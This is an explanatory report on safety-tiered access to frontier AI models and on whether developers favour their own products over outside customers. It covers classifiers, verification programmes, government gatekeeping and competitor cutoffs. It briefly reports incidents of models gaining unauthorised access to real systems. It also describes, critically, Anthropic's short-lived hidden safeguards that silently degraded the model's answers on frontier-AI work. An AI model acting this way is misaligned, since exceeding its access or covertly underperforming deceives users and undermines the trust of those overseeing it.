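# Should safety-tiered access to frontier AI models treat developers' own products and outside customers alike?

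## What is tiered access, and what would equal treatment mean?

Tiered access means giving different users different versions of an AI model, or different safeguards, according to risk and trust. A member of the public may get a model that refuses many questions about hacking, while a vetted security team gets a version that answers them. Developers say they do this for safety, chiefly because a strong model could help someone attack computer systems or misuse biology and chemistry. But developers also sell finished products of their own, and some customers on the lower tiers make competing ones. A safety limit can therefore also determine who has the better product, so it matters whether the developer's own products are subject to it too.

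### From model to application

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) divides every familiar AI product into two parts: an application, such as a chatbot, and the foundation model it runs on, a large model trained on broad data that can serve many applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. An application that the model's developer sells under its own name is the developer's own product.

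Developers also sell the model by itself through an application programming interface (API). The buyer's software sends requests to the model and receives its answers, and the buyer pays by volume. A firm that buys access this way is an outside customer, and many outside customers use the model to build products they sell. A developer can therefore compete with its own customers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a program that writes and revises software on instruction. It also sells API access to its Claude models to the makers of Cursor, Windsurf and Replit, which compete with Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, see the same conflict at Google, which has built its Gemini models into search, Gmail and Maps, and at OpenAI, which has been buying makers of coding, finance and health applications.

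Some of these customers can switch to another developer's models. Windsurf, for example, lets its users choose among more than 20 models from half a dozen developers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) notes that software for routing requests between models makes switching easier. But a firm that has built its product around one model's features has to do a lot of rebuilding and retesting before it can leave, and the argument over equal treatment depends in large part on how many firms are in that position.

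### What can differ between tiers

The idea predates the current models. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) described developers offering "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of distributing copies, restricting how people use it, and preventing them from getting around the restrictions. This requires the developer to run the model on its own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, cap it, cut off a user, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

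Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, describe access as a grid. The rows are user groups (governments, trusted auditors, researchers, and the public). The columns are styles of access, ranging from a chat window through an API and fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data) to a full download. Each cell is a separate decision. Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, but Toh and Jain would give them to public bodies.

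The most visible difference is the version of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes them in its system card as two configurations of one new model. They differ mainly in their safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block or reroute the risky ones. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model, which Anthropic expected to happen in under 5 percent of sessions. That average can mislead, because a firm selling a writing assistant would hardly notice the rerouting, while it could affect most of the business of a firm selling a tool that looks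 for security flaws.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given period, matter most to customers with heavy traffic. Data retention also matters for competition, though less obviously, because an outside customer that competes with the developer has its users' traffic held by a rival. With the June release, Anthropic began keeping traffic for 30 days to catch misuse. Customers objected, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the alternative Anthropic later offered, with privacy equivalent to retaining no data.

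Access can also differ in timing. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before other firms could. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) describes such head starts as a competition concern that will grow as models spread through the economy. A developer's own product teams can have the longest head start, since they may work with a model before any customer knows it exists.

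Access to a better tier can be worth a lot. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology firms early use of Claude Mythos Preview. Glasswing is a trusted-access programme, a scheme in which vetted users get a stronger model or fewer refusals than the public. Firms with access more than doubled the software flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without it. Independent researchers, who find flaws and sell them to the firms concerned, reported about half as many in the participants' code, but stayed in business and turned to other firms' code. Because the participants were Anthropic's partners and not its own products, the study is not evidence that Anthropic favours its own products. It does show that people outside a restricted tier can quickly lose ground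 to those inside it, at least in finding software flaws.

### What counts as the developer's own use

People who ask whether a developer "follows its own rules" may have different activities in mind. The simplest is selling a product that runs on a model anyone can buy. When Claude Code uses the same Claude version that Anthropic sells through its API, any unequal treatment must be in details such as speed, limits, price and when new features arrive.

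Access works differently when a restricted model runs inside a product. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 now powered Claude Security, the company's scanner for software flaws. A user points the scanner at code and gets back a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. According to Anthropic (2026), "the model runs behind the scan and returns findings only". This is output-only access, meaning that the user gets a defined result from a fixed tool but cannot prompt the model. The safety case for it is decent, because someone who cannot write prompts cannot ask for a working attack, although a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. But a firm that builds a scanner on the public model now has a competitor that uses a stronger one. Anthropic said that partners' security tools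 would get Mythos 5 "soon", which would narrow the gap only for those partners.

Internal use, by the developer's own staff and research systems, may involve no product at all. Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard of disclosed flaws that it searches open-source software with Claude models, including an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, and that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. It would be odd to call this unfair competition, but Korinek and Vipra point out that a laboratory with better in-house models makes faster progress on the next one, so a private advantage can later become a market advantage. Identical safeguards would also fit some internal work badly, because evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. They had done so in the incidents discussed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*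 (2026), in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those incidents are also a reason not to assume that internal use is harmless.

### Same access, same safeguards or same criteria

"Equal treatment" is just as ambiguous. It could mean the same access, so that an outside customer may buy whatever model the developer's own product runs on, in the same version, at the same speed and from the same day. If Claude Security runs on Mythos 5, a competing scanner may too. The sample law that Ramzanali and Rajan attach to their paper is close to this reading. It forbids unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers in speed, rate limits and the availability of model versions, among other things, and it counts the developer's own applications as customers.

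Equal treatment could instead mean the same safeguards, with identical classifiers, logging and retention whoever makes the application. A developer can meet this standard by tightening the rules on its own product, without giving anyone a stronger model. It can also keep its best model to itself, provided the safeguards match. Conversely, a developer can give customers the same model its own product uses but apply filters to them that it doesn't apply to the product. People who argue about fairness without specifying which of these arrangements they object to will not resolve their disagreement.

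Equal treatment could also mean applying the same published criteria to everyone. The developer would state in advance what applicants must show and hold its own product teams to the same conditions. Results may still differ, since a firm with poor identity checks would fail. Kembery and Reed argued for something close to this in 2024, although they were concerned more with responsible release than with competition. They found developers' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque", and observed that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties without explaining what made a party trusted. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly warns that the defensive benefits of a fully closed model depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions".

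Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest of these duties to reconcile with safety, and probably the easiest to manipulate. A developer can choose conditions that its own product is certain to meet. For example, a rule that the developer must be able to observe every step of an application's work sounds neutral, but the developer's own application will always pass. Publication at least lets a rejected applicant see the rule and dispute it.

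How much a duty of equal treatment requires depends on who counts as "similarly situated." *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) also limits its proposed duty to similarly situated buyers, and only after allowing for objective differences in cost and risk. Someone who believes that a developer can always supervise its own product better than a stranger's will conclude that no outside customer is ever similarly situated, so the duty requires nothing. The duty has real force if outsiders can earn equivalent trust.

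### Why a supplier may serve its rivals badly

Developers have a strong reason to serve outside customers well, because these customers pay. But they may also have a reason to engage in foreclosure, which means using control over an input to weaken or exclude rivals who need it. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (Zenger, 2020) lists the usual forms as a higher price, lower quality, and a smaller quantity. A supplier can do this only if the input is important and hard to replace, and it also needs an incentive.

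A developer has an incentive to degrade its service to an outside customer if it can recapture enough of that customer's users with its own product. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer earns a margin of 10 on each person who uses an outside customer's coding agent, which runs on the developer's model, and 30 on each person who uses its own agent. If it degrades the service and 100 users leave the customer's product, it loses 100 × 10 = 1,000 in wholesale margin. If 40 of those users move to its own agent, it gains 40 × 30 = 1,200 and comes out 200 ahead, even though it loses the other 60. The break-even recapture rate is the wholesale margin divided by the own-product margin, here 10/30, or one third. If the wholesale margin were 20, the developer would have to recapture two thirds of the users to break even, so the same move would lose it money.

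The outside customer may also switch to another developer's model and keep its users. If all 100 stay with it, the first developer loses the 1,000 and recaptures nobody, so the ease of switching matters a great deal. Competition economists call such sums vertical arithmetic, and Zenger treats them as indicative only. They hold prices fixed and normally test a complete cut-off, although a partial worsening of terms is typically more profitable. Integration can also benefit users, because a firm that owns both layers need not add a margin at each one and may charge less.

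Besanson turns the same trade-off into a formal model, in which a developer gives its own application better service than its rivals' when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the developer's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. Together they measure the business the developer could win by widening the quality gap. On the right, p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival is in the market, η is how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rival receives. Together these measure the API revenue the developer puts at risk. Besanson fills in values for real firms, many of them judgement calls, and finds a gap of almost zero for Anthropic's consumer chatbot, because business and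 API sales brought in about 80 percent of the company's revenue. Besanson identifies coding agents as a segment to watch, but found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

In Besanson's analysis, the further ahead a stronger model is and the more customers the developer excludes, the more the developer gains by withholding it altogether. The advantage lasts as long as the developer holds the model back. In practice, it would also end if another developer sold an equally good model. The analysis leaves out this possibility because it includes only one developer.

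Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was limiting access out of caution or to shut out competitors. Besanson and Celani point out that a customer cannot see its place in the queue or the rules that decide which features it gets, and that a developer can attribute differences in access to capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. Often that explanation will be true, but the controls that let a developer stop a hacker would also let it hold back a competitor.

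Telephone regulation is the closest comparison, because telephone companies owned lines that their competitors needed and also sold retail service over them. Regulators spent years writing equal-treatment duties for these companies and checking compliance, so there is a record of how such duties work in practice. One of these duties, equivalence of inputs, requires a supplier to give rivals the same product it gives its own retail arm, at the same price, through the same systems and processes, and on the same timescale.

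## Who can use which version of the strongest models today?

The strength of the telephone comparison depends on what AI developers withhold and from whom. As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a strong general model to the public and reserve a more permissive model for vetted customers, mainly for security work. Both companies started with small groups of chosen users and later added tiers that firms can apply to join.

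### How Anthropic's closed group became three tiers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing and did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: three companies with large cloud businesses (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of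 a word.

The selection included some competitors, such as Google, which trains rival models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software. But most firms that Anthropic had not picked had no application form, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access over the following two months. In early June Anthropic added about 150 members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications companies among them, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gives infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers priority in later rounds.

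A week after that expansion, Anthropic split access between the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, and Anthropic charged the same for both models, $10 and $50 per million tokens. Later pairs have kept this arrangement but narrowed the restrictions. Under Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, the public model may look for software flaws but not write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Requests for exploits, for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and for scans of compiled programs still go to Anthropic's weaker Opus models.

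Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of what a customer loses on the public tier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The two are the same model, so the gap comes from tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are almost level on a science benchmark, at 74.6 and 75.3 percent. But on offensive security tasks, Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic tested it with its classifiers set to block requests.

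On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger application scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides access into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals may apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for organisations only and for up to 75 users.
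- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, again for organisations only, with up to 25 users.

All three tiers include the Mythos models but differ in what their safeguards permit. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models, whereas Anthropic reviews each new applicant in depth with the US government. This gives an organisation that Anthropic picked in April an advantage over a similar one applying now.

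### The terms for Mythos 5.2

The current model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted customers pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same price Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to verified American public-sector security teams through GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

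Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* keeps the 30-day retention rule as the default. When Anthropic introduced that rule in June, it promised not to train models on the traffic, to use it only for safety, and to log every time an employee looked at it. Those promises address part of a competitor's worry about handing its traffic to a rival, if the competitor believes them. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control and automated monitoring runs there. Until it is ready, eligible customers whose existing agreements say Anthropic keeps no data can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms.

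The retention rule also affects customers who buy through other clouds. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme normally requires, so only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption can take part for now.

### One application from start to finish

A penetration-testing firm applies for Red Team Access through an administrator of its API or Enterprise account, according to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The administrator applies once for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number. They also prove their own identity with a physical passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, holds both the document and the selfie.

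The firm then has to show that it does the work it claims to do. Any one of these is enough:

- a listing as an authority that assigns CVE numbers, the standard catalogue numbers for software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams
- recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation

A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with recognised certificates, and supplies a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A firm founded last month could not use this second route, but it could be credited for a flaw found by one of its testers. These criteria are fairly good for equal treatment because applicants can read them in advance and outsiders could check most of the evidence.

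The firm must also attest that its security includes phishing-resistant logins, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. The instructions conflict on API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model. Red Team applicants are asked in one passage to replace keys every seven days and told in a later one to turn them off.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. A firm that already qualifies for Defense Access gets that while it waits. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists possible grounds for refusal: Anthropic cannot verify the firm, the firm's main business is not defence, its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies, or a government could force it to hand over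 access. Competing with Anthropic is not on the list, though the phrase "the nature of the work" gives Anthropic a lot of discretion.

After approval, the administrator still has to assign the new access to a separate workspace and add only people on the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The testers can then use the model to carry out authorised attacks, imitate known attackers and build offensive tools. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious purpose, and the biology safeguards stay in place. The classifiers still make mistakes, so they may sometimes block permitted work.

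Anthropic retains the firm's traffic, and automated systems flag suspicious use for people to review. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under an older scheme with a single level of access, Anthropic sent an approval email in September. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) tied permission to the uses the applicant had described and offered a form for reporting mistaken blocks. So the firm can contest a mistaken block, but Anthropic, which may also be its competitor, decides whether to remove it from the programme.

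### Using that access to serve customers

Our penetration-testing firm still cannot use Mythos for a client, because approval by default covers only work on a firm's own code, products and systems. A company whose business is testing other people's systems needs a second approval for each service it sells. Anthropic calls such an offering a managed service. The firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives a finished report or patch without prompting the model or seeing its raw answers. The firm names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

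Access for products has been harder to get. Anthropic divides them into constrained products, such as a scanner whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, and unconstrained products, which include anything that lets customers write prompts. In October a firm could only express interest in offering either. Anthropic now accepts applications for constrained products, but only at the Defense Access level and with data retention on. Unconstrained products remain closed. Anthropic's own Claude Security had been running on a Mythos model since August. An outside scanner company that Anthropic had not chosen as an early integration partner had to wait at least until some time after the October launch for a public route to the same model.

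A third-party coding tool built on Claude can also let users link their own verified accounts and use the access those accounts have. This works for Defense and Red Team Access but not for Specialized Access, and only if the tool supports the programme. A rival to Claude Code can therefore provide a Mythos model to a verified penetration tester, even though it has no general right to offer one.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

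OpenAI began earlier, in February 2026, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable security model at the time, and a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether the person asking wants to repair them or exploit them. OpenAI therefore proposed to judge the user as well as the request, and offered more permissive models by invitation. It also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, before describing the three-level arrangement in May.

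OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two requests. The first is for a working demonstration of a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the demonstration. The second is to run the attack against a live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, and GPT-5.5-Cyber carries it out. OpenAI reserved the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.

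Applicants have to prove their identity and show that their work is defensive and authorised. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their staff log in through a system that resists phishing.

In August OpenAI expanded its Daybreak security project into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it was limited to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks. Daybreak Red members need separate approval to use it, as well as single sign-on and multi-factor login, according to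 TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. OpenAI has said it will extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers.

The restricted product changed over these months. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the new model as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws. The model developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the earlier general model GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rates the new model's cyber capability as Critical under its own safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

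To treat an outside customer equally, Anthropic could provide the restricted model by changing the safeguards on the model that customer already buys. An OpenAI customer would need a separate model, which costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, well above the price of OpenAI's general models. At those prices, a small firm could still be at a disadvantage even with equal access.

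### When the government chose the customers

In June 2026 the US government took over some of the decisions about who gets access. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two announcements made on 26 June. OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 of these customers, and OpenAI had not named any of them. Hours later Anthropic said the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again.

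Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for a time while a few organisations could use the version with fewer. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and product chief of an AI security company, reviewed research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the procedure: "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI complied, but said such approval should not become the long-term default and that it expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

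Anthropic later restored Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to admit others, including foreign partners. Anthropic has since made in-depth review of Specialized Access applicants a regular part of its programme. A duty of equal treatment that bound only developers would not cover choices like these, since a developer could truthfully say that the government had decided who got access.

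### Access for biology

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers whose work the biology safeguards interrupt. It started later than the security scheme and on narrower terms. In September, R&D World described it as open by invitation to selected US organisations. Life scientists can now apply, and approved participants get Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, and its other safeguards stay on.

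Public users have also benefited from revised biology classifiers, which Anthropic reported in September fired 85 percent less often on harmless medical and elementary questions than the original Fable 5 classifiers had. But research and development queries still go to an Opus model. A company selling an assistant for drug designers would therefore gain little from the revision, because its customers mostly ask research and development questions.

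### What the developers' own products run on

Anthropic's main coding product gets no visible exemption from the public tier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the model for Claude Code and the API at the same time. When Anthropic narrowed its cyber classifiers in September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session, so the classifiers operate there too. One difference is that most Claude applications automatically send a flagged request to an Opus model, whereas an API customer has to configure that fallback. This takes a competitor some engineering time but does not deny it access to anything.

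Anthropic's security services have better access. Besides Claude Security, Anthropic launched a free scanner in October that runs its strongest models on open-source projects that opt in. Anthropic (2026) presents the scanner as help for maintainers short of resources. It probably does help them, but it may also take work from firms that sell similar scans.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to the same approved customers through both its API and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was also planning a security product to help customers deploy the model. If that product reaches customers who cannot get the model, OpenAI will have the same split between product and model access that Anthropic has with Claude Security.

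A developer's staff can start using a model earlier than anyone else. Anthropic's researchers spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to find flaws before the April announcement, though some partners also had it for several weeks. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of their 14 targets yielded candidates that the company is investigating.

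In the table below, "not found" means the information is missing but may still turn up in a public document. The largest gaps concern Google's access programmes and OpenAI's arrangements for biology.

| Model or tier | The public | Vetted customers | Developer's own products | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No access | Project Glasswing members | Not found | Used it for several weeks before the announcement |
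| Claude Fable 5.2 | Full access, but many cyber and biology requests go to Opus models | Can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Claude Code | Not found |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, security | No access | Defense, Red Team or Specialized Access | Claude Security | Not found |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, biology | No access | Life Sciences Verification Program | Not found | Mythos 5 for protein design; 5.2 not found |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals; GPT-5.5-Cyber for some infrastructure defenders | Not found | Not found |
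| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | No access at first; date of wider release not found | About 20 government-approved customers at first | Not found | Not found |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Codex, for the same customers; model behind the planned security product not found | Not found |
| OpenAI models, biology | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Google's Gemini 4 | General model; safeguards not found | Not found | Gemini models in search, Gmail and Maps; versions not found | Not found |

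## Have safety reasons coincided with the exclusion of competitors?

Safety reasons have coincided with the exclusion of competitors, but safety has never been the only reason. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off or limited competitors' access in four well-documented cases. Only the two from 2026 were based partly on safety, alongside contract terms that also protect the developer from competition.

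The reasons developers gave, and the ones outsiders suspected, fall under safety, contract, capacity and rivalry. If a restriction is meant for safety, the developer should apply it equally to non-competitors that pose the same risk, and should relax it when the risk goes away. If the reason is a shortage of computing capacity, the shortage should also affect other customers and users of the developer's own product. Contract reasons are harder to separate from rivalry, because the contracts forbid some kinds of competition.

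### Windsurf, June 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and it competed with Windsurf's coding tool. That spring, OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, it gave Windsurf no direct access, although Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar. In early June, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic also ended nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

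Windsurf gave its account in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, still hosts. It said it had told Anthropic that it wanted to keep recommending Claude and had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". Other hosts could supply some Claude capacity, but not enough at short notice. Windsurf therefore removed Claude models for free and trial users unless they brought their own API key, and it cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

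Anthropic first said it had cut Windsurf's access to Claude to prioritise capacity. A few days later, its co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported sale to OpenAI was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan called it "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, though he also mentioned limited computing resources. But OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the deal.

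In this case, an Anthropic founder acknowledged the rivalry, and nobody raised safety. A capacity shortage may explain why Anthropic had to choose between customers, but not why Windsurf lost its access while similar tools kept theirs. Windsurf's users could also keep using Claude with their own keys, and those requests need computing power too.

Later events are even stronger evidence. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought what remained. By 16 July 2025, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Devin is a coding agent like Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a competitor as long as OpenAI wasn't going to own it.

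The damage to Windsurf seems to have been modest. A Windsurf vice-president told TechTalks (*Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact*, 2025) that usage had not dropped significantly, although restoring Claude was users' most common request. This is the company's own account, and the outage lasted a few weeks, during which customers had a workaround. A longer cut to a firm with fewer alternatives could do much more damage.

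### OpenAI's own access, August 2025

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, citing breach of contract. Wired reported the cutoff on 1 August. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, train competing models, or reverse-engineer the service, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. An Anthropic spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

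OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, said that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Wired's sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's models on coding, creative writing and prompts about subjects such as self-harm.

The two accounts differ on what OpenAI did with its access. Evaluating a rival's model is very different from using its coding agent to help build a new model, or training on its answers. Usage logs could probably show which of these OpenAI was doing, but outsiders do not have them.

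Even a proven breach would not rule out rivalry as the motive, since the clause exists to restrain rivals. OpenAI competes with Claude through its own models and with Claude Code through Codex. Read literally, a ban on building competing products might also cover Cursor, yet Anthropic kept supplying it. Anthropic seems to have been fairly consistent towards companies that train frontier models. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that in January 2026 Anthropic banned developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had been using Claude through Cursor, and that AI laboratories commonly refuse to let one another use their models. Distinguishing model developers from application makers is defensible, but the distinction is based on how customers compete and reveals little about how safe they are.

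When Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to Claude, safety came up only as something the block might harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

### Building language models with Fable 5, June 2026

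Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction on using the model to develop other frontier language models. The restriction covered work such as building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), running training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the restriction's original wording from the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

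Unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, these limits were hidden. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, without Anthropic telling the user. Anthropic could weaken its answers by rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

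Researchers objected at once. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, disliked having a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Anthropic's own researchers had extensively used Mythos 5, the version without these limits, before its release.

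Anthropic backed down within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that making them robust takes time. Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it ship the model sooner with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

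The restriction itself stayed, and Anthropic has given several reasons for it:

- **Safety.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a worry about speeding up other developers whose systems could be as risky as Anthropic's own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic also says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.
- **Contract.** Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argues that classifiers stop the people most willing to break those terms.
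- **National security.** A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

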